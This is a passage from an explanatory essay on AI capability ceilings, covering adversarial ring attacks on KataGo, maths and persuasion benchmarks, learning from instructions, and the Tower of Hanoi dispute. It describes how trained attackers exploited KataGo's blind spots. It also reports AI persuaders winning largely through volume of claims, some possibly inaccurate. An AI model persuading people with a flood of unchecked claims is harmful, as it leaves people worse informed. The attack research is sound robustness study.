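A second attacker, trained against this protected version, found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

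This attack won 97% of games against an unprotected KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Even with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and the attacker played Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose.

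An Elo rating can't represent these results. The attacker's 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the attacker would be rated higher still. Yet KataGo would beat those amateurs easily. KataGo plays at an extremely high level against normal opponents but at a low level against an opponent who has studied its weakness, so a single ceiling doesn't describe its performance.

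KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against them. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, in case the usual design caused the weakness.

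| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version trained for nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

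Every defence failed against new attackers, although against some defences the attackers needed more computing power to train or won less often when KataGo searched more. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with small changes that a human would hardly notice. A different kind of attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which the program meets only opponents that play the way it does.

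The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws a stronger conclusion in its title. One reader in the discussion suggests that KataGo may either handle rings correctly apart from a bug or two, or make so many misjudgements that a new attacker can always find another. The later experiments favour the second possibility but don't establish it, because most of the attacks belonged to one family. Calling KataGo weaker than humans on this evidence would be misleading, since it still beats every professional who plays normally.

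The 2026 networks may resist these attacks better than the May 2024 network did, but the switch to transformers is little reason to expect this, because Tseng and colleagues' own transformer fared badly.

The case also shows that a high ceiling implies little about the other capacities. KataGo plays only Go, and it needed millions of games to learn. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a beginner how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo cannot learn from an explanation, and extra training on thousands of ring positions protected it only against rings similar to those it had seen. It seems to lack a general idea of a ring, which amateurs pick up easily.

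### Short and long time budgets

A contest with a single time limit can also give the wrong idea of who has the higher ceiling. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench, in which AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning research tasks under several time budgets. The agents scored higher when time was short because they could write and test code very quickly, but the experts made better use of extra hours and scored higher when time was long. Their curves crossed much as those of learners A and B did.

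RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest because developers replaced the models it tested long ago. METR now tracks the length of the tasks that agents can complete, and other researchers have built tests closer to real research. *ARE-bench* (2026) draws on researchers' working sessions and files, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents open scientific problems.

### Mathematics

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how quickly an apparent limit can disappear. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

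The two percentages come from different sets of problems, so the increase is approximate. The correction addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and those errors may have lowered earlier scores. But they could hardly explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. The low score of 2025 was clearly not a ceiling for AI systems in general, although it may have been one for the models of the time.

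The new score is close to the test's maximum, so it can't show how much better than Astra a future model might be. It also can't show how far Astra is above the best mathematicians, because people already know the answers to the test's problems. Epoch's set of 68 open Erdős problems, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, avoids this second limit. Nobody had solved these problems when Epoch chose them, so each solution would go beyond what people had achieved on that problem. A solution still might not require more than human ability, since some open problems have simply attracted little attention.

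### Persuasion

Persuasion has no set of correct answers to score against and no obvious maximum, so researchers have to compare persuaders with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

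The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the proposals, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with the control group |
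|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

Coaching may have helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, so the AI's advantage doesn't come from averaging a few brilliant persuaders with weaker ones.

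Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, which would have taken the debaters nearly nine minutes at their pace of about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total number, so some of this persuasion may have left people worse informed.

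*Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI might out-persuade people for other reasons, such as tireless patience and the ability to choose the best of many drafts. The experiments don't rule these out, but they suggest that a large volume of claims is enough. This fits an earlier result reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) that factual detail mattered more than personalisation or a larger model.

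In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Much of the effect was temporary. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

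### How much room is there above human level?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that tasks like chess, where machines can far surpass people, are relatively rare. They think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than them at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't expect progress to stop, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them.

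Others think that human limits are accidents of biology. Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, that nerve signals travel far more slowly than electronic ones, and that a brain runs on about 20 watts. These figures give no reason to think that evolution stopped at the best possible level for chess or mathematics. The argument is convincing about the learner but incomplete, because the task can also limit performance, as in noughts and crosses, where even a brain a million times faster could only draw against perfect play.

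*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, compares their position with past doubts about chess programs and describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. The persuasion experiments support this only in part. They show that skilled human persuaders fall well short of what is possible in a written conversation of about 14 minutes. But Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the experiments leave that largely untested. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interests, and giving a few pence to a popular charity is a very mild case.

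The AI could write faster than people, whose typing speed is limited by their hands and brains, and this is the sort of biological limit that Legg has in mind. But the AI was no more persuasive than the debaters at the same speed, so there is little sign that it had found better arguments. A team of people writing replies together might close some of the gap. The effect also faded, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on outside limits, since a better persuader can't simply remove the limits of an audience's attention and memory.

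None of the contests above tests their prediction about forecasting. In terms of the earlier formula, they think trained forecasters' own errors are small and most of the remaining error is noise. Even if they are right about the information people use now, an AI system that found relevant facts in millions of documents could reduce the noise. Weather forecasts improved in this way as satellites and computers revealed patterns that had once looked random. Election forecasts may improve less, because some voters haven't yet decided and no document records what they will do.

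Mathematics leaves plenty of room above the best humans, because a valid proof contains no noise and the supply of unsolved problems shows no sign of running out. Chess and Go also left plenty of room, though perfect play sets a limit. How far a ceiling can lie above human level therefore depends on the task. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, distinguishes superhuman AI, which may be only slightly better than the best people, from superintelligence, which vastly exceeds them in every practically important field. The Go results fit the description of superintelligence within one game, at least against ordinary opponents, while the persuasion results are closer to the description of superhuman AI.

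## Instruction experiments: verbal learning

Players of ARC-AGI-3 get no instructions. In tests that do give instructions, a tester can measure verbal learning by how much they reduce the experience a learner needs. If a learner needs 200 trials without instructions and 50 after reading them, the instructions have saved 150 trials.

The number of trials that an explanation saves depends on the target score that the tester chooses. For learner B in the first section, an explanation worth 50 points saves 547 trials in reaching 40 points and 747 in reaching 80. The saving also depends on the message. Someone who is told the six-digit code for a door saves about 500,000 attempts on average, though remembering six digits takes little intelligence. To compare two learners, a tester has to give both the same message and leave them something to work out.

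A saving can also come from recalling prior knowledge or copying examples, rather than applying a stated rule. Suppose a textbook for an invented language explains that a noun forms its plural by repeating its first syllable, and gives the example *tamo, tatamo*. It also says that a noun starting with a vowel takes *-n* instead, but gives no example. A student who speaks a similar language may already know both rules. One who writes *tatamo* may have copied it, and one who writes *kikiru* as the plural of *kiru* may have imitated the example without reading the explanation. But a student who doesn't already know the vowel rule must apply the textbook's explanation to write *amin* as the plural of *ami*. Testers can check for recall by asking people who haven't read the book, and for copying by removing the examples or asking about cases they don't cover.

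### People teaching people

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, compared learning from a description with learning from examples. They split 224 people into teacher-student pairs. The teacher clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species. The species' definition could be as simple as "bugs without wings" or combine several features with "and" and "or". The teacher then explained the species to the student in an online chat, and both had to pick out its members from 50 new pictures.

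The students had seen no examples, yet on average they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. Recall and copying can't explain this, because the species were invented and the test pictures were new. The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. On average, students disagreed with their own teacher on 11.1 of the 50 pictures, and with another student's teacher for the same species on 13.5.

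Learning from conversation took 57 seconds less than learning from pictures, but this comparison is weak. Teachers had to click on all 50 pictures even if they understood the species after 20, and the researchers timed only the typing in the chat, not the pauses for reading and thought. The experiment also can't show how many examples the words replaced, because nobody tested the teachers partway through the pictures.

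A later experiment comes closer to measuring how much experience verbal instruction can replace. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano et al., 2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games with two lives per game, then left a message about each game for the next player, who could later edit it and pass it on. The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before.

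Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, chains and individuals reached the same level in roughly the same number of lives. The eighth player in a chain had seven predecessors with two lives each, so a message, typically six sentences long, helped about as much as 14 lives of practice.

That estimate is rough because the lone players came from an earlier study and continued from the level where they had died, while everyone in a chain started at the first level. Players in a chain also met the same levels as their predecessors, so a message could contain a route through a level as well as a rule of the game. *Language and Experience* (2025) repeated the design with a computational model instead of people. It reports improvement over ten generations in every game that the model had not mastered immediately,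 with occasional setbacks in two of them.

### Programs that take advice

AI researchers have long wanted machines to learn from being told things. In 1959, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by telling it facts and goals rather than by rewriting it. The statements would be in formal logic, and the program would deduce from them what to do.

Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, instead used a text written in ordinary English, the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II. Their program started with very little information about what the words meant, since only 135 words in the manual matched labels in the game, though standard software supplied the grammar of each sentence. At each turn, the program simulated 500 continuations of the game and learned from their scores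 which moves worked and which sentences were relevant to those moves. It could therefore learn to associate the word "river" with places on the map that had rivers.

With the manual, the program won 53.7% of games against the built-in opponent within 100 turns, while a similar program without text won 26.1%. When Branavan and colleagues scrambled the manual's words, the program still won 40.3%. About half of the improvement therefore came from the larger neural network that handled the text, and the other half, about 13 points, came from the manual's content.

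That program had to learn to read by playing. Language models can already read when they start a game, but their pretraining data may include its strategy guides, so it is harder for researchers to show that a model learned anything from a manual. Epoch AI has studied how a strategy guide affects models' learning of a game, but since September 2026 it has analysed these experiments internally instead of publishing interactive charts.

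### A language from one grammar book

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues put a Kalamang grammar book in a model's input and asked the model to translate between Kalamang and English. They chose Kalamang because it was not in models' training data, which reduced the chance that the model was recalling the language. The results suggested that a model could learn a language from a linguist's explanation of it.

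The book also contained more than 1,000 example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations and tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on each part. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely a translation matches the letters and words of a reference translation. A gloss labels each part of a sentence with its meaning or grammatical role.

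| Material in the input | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples took up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for almost all of its benefit. The explanations alone still raised scores by 12 to 15 points, which Aycock and colleagues traced to vocabulary rather than to the model applying the rules. Scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the input, and the explanations had no significant benefit beyond the words they contained.

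Translating short sentences may be a poor test of learning grammar, since it depends heavily on vocabulary. A person with the explanations but no dictionary would struggle too, and the book is for linguists, not learners. So Aycock and colleagues also asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged. The model again did at least as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. Adding a structured list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, improved accuracy by up to 3%, which suggests that the model could use some grammatical information when it was in a convenient form.

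The study tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama model, both from 2024. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which should help them apply a written rule step by step. The results are therefore good evidence of how those two models used the book, but not of what current models could do with it.

### Short rules for unfamiliar worlds

A newer experiment, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), tests stated rules more directly, with models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player has to discover that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings, that one button starts a timed operation, and that the other completes it only after a further move. In each life, the player has 13 to 60 moves and can score up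 to 5.

Liu named objects with random made-up words, so models couldn't recall anything useful about them. The layout changed from one life to the next, and a route that worked in one layout worked in another at most 5% of the time. Some models received a note of up to 300 characters that stated the rules, some received nothing, and some played eight lives in a row and kept a full record.

| Model | First life, no note | First life, rules stated | Lives 5–8, no note but full record |
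|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.99 | 4.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 4.96 | 4.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 4.68 | 3.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 4.62 | 2.13 |

The note helped Astra more than four lives of play did. Luna gained even more from it, because it learned little from experience but applied the stated rules almost as well as Astra did. Astra would seem far more capable than Luna if both explored without notes, but only slightly more capable if both were given the rules. Models can therefore differ greatly in sample-efficiency while being similar in verbal learning.

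The near-perfect scores result partly from the design. Liu accepted a world only if a reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached the goal in at least 8 of 10 lives with the note. Several notes stated every rule but failed this check until Liu reworded them. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply a few short, well-worded rules, but not that they will apply whatever rules a document contains. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its code is not public.

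Liu then arranged models in chains like those of Tessler and colleagues, in which each model played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. Unlike the human chains, these did worse than a lone player. For four of the six models, a chain of eight reached the level that a lone player reached after about four lives, and for the other two it did worse than that. Liu's task was harder for a chain because the layouts changed and many rules took several lives to work out.

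Most of the loss in the two strongest models came from writing the notes. When the writer could consult the record of every earlier life, the chain recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra on the ten worlds where each had lost most. The next player still received only 300 characters. The models could use a good note but often hadn't understood the world well enough to write one. The students in Chopra's study were limited in the same way when their teachers had learned the wrong concept.

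### CL-bench

Documents at work are usually much longer than 300 characters, and people don't keep rewriting them until a model succeeds. The benchmark CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether models can learn from such documents. It has 500 contexts, each containing material such as a product manual or a legal code, and 1,899 tasks based on them. The inputs average about 10,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and run up to 65,000.

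Experts wrote the contexts to contain knowledge that models had not learned in pretraining. They invented material (such as the laws of a fictional country), altered real facts and definitions, or drew on obscure and very recent sources. To test whether a model could solve the tasks from memory, Dou and colleagues gave it the tasks without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1% of them. General knowledge may still have helped, since a model could meet many of a task's requirements from memory and still fail the task.

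Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 judges the answers. Its judgments matched those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and human reviewers who checked 100 answers put its accuracy above 90%.

| Category | Material provided | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
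| Domain knowledge | Specialist knowledge, such as fictional laws | 663 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Rule systems | A new game, notation or programming language | 566 | 23.7% | 17% |
| Procedures | Manuals and workflows | 471 | 23.8% | 19% |
| Discovery and simulation | Experimental data or a simulated environment | 199 | 18.1% | 12% |
| All | | 1,899 | 23.7% | 17% |

GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. In the last category, the model often has to discover a law from data instead of reading it, so that category mostly tests something other than verbal learning. Without it, GPT-5.1's score would rise only to 24.4%.

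Differences within a category were larger. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on interpreting regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. Finding and applying an explicit provision seems easier than reasoning from unfamiliar definitions. Success rates also fell as the input got longer.

In one task, a user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material by drone and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro read the documentation and correctly refused to use the command. But its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, and the model never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

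### What the models miss

Zhong, Li and colleagues examined these failures more closely in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026). In their run, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. They first tried twelve existing methods for finding relevant passages, checking answers or reflecting on mistakes. None raised the share of solved tasks by more than one percentage point.

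Zhong and colleagues then sorted the criteria by what they test. About 55% concern local rules for a valid answer, such as a required format, order of steps or check, and 23% concern the answer's factual content. The rest were unclear. For example, a document might require a log to contain a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the warning has understood the facts but broken the rule. A model could infer fewer than a quarter of these local rules from the user's request alone, but almost all of them appear somewhere in the context.

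Zhong and colleagues conclude that local rules are a central bottleneck. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and in 75% of these the missed criterion was a local rule, which gives the conclusion some support. But across the types of local rule that Zhong and colleagues list, GPT-5.1 met about 77% of the criteria, almost the same as its rate for all criteria. Local rules may therefore be a bottleneck mostly because there are so many of them.

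In their most informative experiment, the researchers asked the model to list the local rules before answering, write a draft, check it against the list and correct it. The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules that the criteria tested, so the model could find the rules when asked. The share of solved tasks rose to 28.1%. When the researchers swapped in lists from other tasks, performance fell below its original level, so the extra work alone doesn't explain the gain. The model still failed most tasks with a nearly complete list, so following all the rules at once was probably a larger part of the problem than finding them.

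These papers are weak evidence about the best models of autumn 2026. The follow-up added Qwen3.5-27B, a newer but fairly small model, which solved 14.1% of the tasks in the ordinary way and 19.4% with the list of rules. GPT-5.1, the best scorer in either paper, dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since released several successors. A newer model might not do better, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, but GPT-5.1's 23.7% is a poor guide to what Astra would score.

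### Does strict scoring exaggerate the gap?

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small weaknesses. A model with the same independent chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would need a 96% success rate on each to solve half the tasks. The judge's mistakes compound in the same way. If it wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied criteria, it would fail about one perfect answer in six.

GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria. If mistakes were independent, the model would solve only about 1% of tasks. It solved 22.6%, so its mistakes must cluster, with some answers entirely correct and others missing many criteria. Zhong and colleagues' figures suggest that most failures were not near misses, although the paper describes them that way. Only 281 of the roughly 1,470 failed answers missed just one criterion, and the average failed answer missed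 about five. Forgiving one mistake per task would raise the score to about 37%, which is still far from reliable.

Whether one missed criterion should count as failure depends on the task. Launching a drone without airspace clearance breaks the law, however good the rest of the plan is, but a report in slightly the wrong tone is usually still useful. Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, which takes its results from the public leaderboard, uses only the share of fully solved tasks as its headline measure. A better summary would also report the share of criteria met, and give more weight to the criteria an answer must meet to be usable.

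The results also need a human comparison. Dou and colleagues call learning from context an ability that humans naturally have, but their main results compare models only with one another. These results show that the models of 2025 applied new rules unreliably, but they don't measure how far those models were behind people. A person who read 10,000 tokens of an unfamiliar manual would probably miss some of 17 requirements too, especially without a second look.

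### Broad knowledge, unreliable rule-following

Language models acquire most of their task breadth from text, through pretraining, yet they have trouble with newly stated rules. Pretraining and reading a document are very different ways to learn from words. A common rule of contract law appears in pretraining thousands of times, in textbooks, judgments and contracts that follow it. A newly stated rule may appear only once, many pages before the request it applies to. It may also conflict with what the model learned earlier, as some of CL-bench's altered facts do.

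Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could keep the rule the same while changing how often the document states it and how close it is to the request, then compare rules that agree with common practice to rules that conflict with it. If repetition helped most, the difficulty would be in noticing the rule. If models mainly broke the rules that conflict with common practice, old habits would be a better explanation.

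In either case, tests of what a model already knows are a poor guide to how well it will follow an employer's own rules. A model might draft an excellent standard contract because it has seen so many, and still leave out an unusual clause that the employer's handbook requires.

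## Problem-solving studies: choice of representation

A manual already provides a description of the problem, so following it well doesn't show that a learner could have found a good description without help. Psychologists study this ability with problems that are hard as stated but easy once the solver describes them differently.

### Two puzzles

In the first puzzle, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be picked only once. The first player to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Suppose Ann picks 2, Ben picks 5, Ann picks 8 and Ben picks 4. Ben now threatens to win with 6, since 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, so Ann takes 6. That gives her two ways to win, 2 + 6 + 7 and 1 + 6 + 8, and Ben can block only one. Picking 4 was a mistake, but that's hard to see in advance.

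It's much easier if the players write the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal sums to 15:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

These eight lines are the only ways to make 15 from three different numbers, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Ann held two opposite corners and Ben held the centre. Ben then took a third corner, but an experienced player would have taken a side.

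The square removes the arithmetic, because players no longer have to work out which eight of the 84 possible sets of three numbers win. The number of possible games stays the same, since every game with numbers matches one on the square. The square also makes it obvious that the nine opening moves are, by symmetry, of only three kinds: a corner, a side or the centre. Players can reuse what they already know about noughts and crosses.

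The second puzzle uses a chessboard and dominoes that each cover two squares. Thirty-two dominoes can cover the full board. The solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain when two opposite corners are cut off. A person cannot realistically try every arrangement, since even the full board has almost 13 million complete coverings. But every domino covers one black and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Thirty-one dominoes would need 31 of each, so they cannot cover the remaining squares.

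Here the new description removes nearly all of the search. The solver can ignore where the dominoes go and compare the number of squares of each colour, which works just as well on a board with 10,000 squares. But equal numbers don't guarantee a covering. Suppose someone removes the two squares next to a corner and two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere. Thirty squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner.

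### Experiments with people

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) measured how much the description matters in the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks of different sizes stands on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The researchers rewrote the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as stories about monsters holding globes. In some versions, three monsters pass globes to one another, so the monsters represent the pegs and the globes represent the disks. In others, each monster keeps its globe but changes the globe's size, so the monsters represent the disks and the sizes represent the pegs. With three disks, every version has the same 27 arrangements and equivalent legal moves between them.

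People took about twice as long when the globes changed size as when they changed hands. Across a wider set of versions, the hardest took 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with disks and pegs. Every version had the same number of possible arrangements, so that number can't explain the difference. Kotovsky and colleagues found that people explored until they could plan two moves ahead and then finished quickly. In the harder versions, the rules took so much effort to apply that people reached this point late. The 16-fold difference may be partly due to the procedure, since other researchers found much smaller differences when people worked on a computer instead of thinking aloud with pencil and paper.

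Earlier work by Hayes and Simon found that people nearly always kept the representation that a problem's wording suggested, even though someone stuck on a monster-story version of the Tower of Hanoi could translate it into disks and pegs. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had solved a version with moves did no better on their first attempt at one with changing sizes, and a benefit appeared only on the third attempt.

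Kaplan and Simon (1990) used the chessboard puzzle to study what prompts people to change their description of a problem. Each person saw a board whose squares were blank, coloured, or labelled with alternating words, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank board, and needed fewer hints. These words add no more information than the colours do, but they are unexpected on a chessboard, which suggests that the pairing matters. People can easily dismiss the colours as decoration because chessboards usually have them.

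Prior knowledge can have a similar effect. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts did better on this puzzle but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. Presumably they already pay attention to the colours of squares, since a bishop always stays on squares of one colour, so they have less to restructure.

Hints don't always help, though. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes an experiment in which 168 people tried to rearrange matchsticks that formed five squares. One hint narrowed down where to start and another encouraged people to see the figure differently, but neither had much effect by itself.

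Ho and colleagues (2022) studied a more everyday kind of choice, which details to leave out. People planned routes through mazes with several obstacles, then reported how aware they had been of each one or tried to remember where it was. The researchers' model assumes that people choose the simplified maze with the highest value of

U − C,

where U is how well a plan based on the simplified maze works in the real one, and C is the effort of keeping its obstacles in mind. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, each costs 1 point to keep in mind, and only two affect the best route. If the best route is worth 20 points, a planner who represents all seven nets 13 and one who represents just those two nets 18. A planner who ignores every obstacle might walk into a wall, take a detour worth 15, and net 15.

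As the model predicted, people were more aware of the obstacles that mattered to their plans and remembered them better. The model doesn't explain how people identify these obstacles, since working out which ones matter seems to require most of the planning that the simplification is supposed to save. It also covers only the removal of details, whereas someone who solves the domino puzzle on a blank board has to add the two colours.

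### Who chooses for machines?

Saul Amarel (1968) showed how much describing a problem differently can reduce the search a computer needs to solve it. In his example, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where any missionaries are present. A program that tracks which bank each person and the boat are on has 2⁷ = 128 arrangements to consider. If it records only the number of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank and the position of the boat, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, of which the safety rule allows 20. Amarel rewrote the problem several times, and each version needed less search than the last. He hoped that such examples would eventually help programs choose their own representations, but in the paper he made all the changes himself.

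*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that people still choose the representations machines use. Chess programs, for example, became possible because someone decided to represent the game as a tree of moves and replies. For language models, Roitblat says the human contributions include the training data, the network's design, the way of turning words into numbers, the training task and the prompt, while the model only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls these human contributions "anthropogenic debt" and argues that a generally intelligent system would have to create its own representations.

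One of Roitblat's cases is a set of visual puzzles by Mikhail Bongard, in which the solver has to say what six drawings share that six others lack. In 2018, the developer Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. It did passably on a simplified version of the puzzles, in which it had to choose which of two images belonged with a group. Roitblat credits most of the intelligence in this system to Kharagorgiev, who had turned an open-ended problem into a multiple-choice one.

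The argument is convincing in that case, but the general list leaves out some of what machines do. When a neural network adjusts its parameters, it forms an internal representation that nobody wrote down. AlphaGo Zero's developers gave it the board and the rules, but it learned from self-play how to tell a good position from a bad one. Roitblat's standard would also exclude a lot of human problem-solving. Most people who know the colouring argument read it somewhere, and even those who discover it are given a board that is already coloured.

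Roitblat also claims that current models can report known solutions to insight problems but couldn't solve one that nobody had solved. Recent mathematical results by AI make the second claim doubtful, although a proof alone doesn't show whether the model or its users found the helpful description of the problem.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A 2025 dispute about reasoning models partly concerned the choice of representation. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi. The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, because the solver must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. That is 31 moves for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 32,767 for 15.

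Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks but began to fail at about 8. The accuracy of all five reasoning models in the study eventually fell to almost zero. Near that point they also started to reason less, although they had room to continue. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a generalisable ability to solve such problems.

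*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that the test mostly measured the ability to write long lists. It reports preliminary trials in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. It also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in this puzzle takes only a trivial decision.

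The limit on output explains some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, the list of moves for 15 disks needs over 300,000, while Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. But the list for 8 disks needs only about 2,600, so accumulated errors are a better explanation for failures at that size. A model that has learned the correct method but gets each move right only 99% of the time would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks in 73% of attempts and the 255 moves for 8 disks in only 8%.

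A constant rate of slips doesn't explain all the failures. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, a relative of Amarel's puzzle, it went wrong after about four moves, although the solution took only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen fewer examples of this puzzle in training. Their River Crossing results are also flawed because some of the puzzles they set had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out.

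The table shows who made each choice in the Tower of Hanoi tests.

| Condition | Description of the puzzle | Method | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
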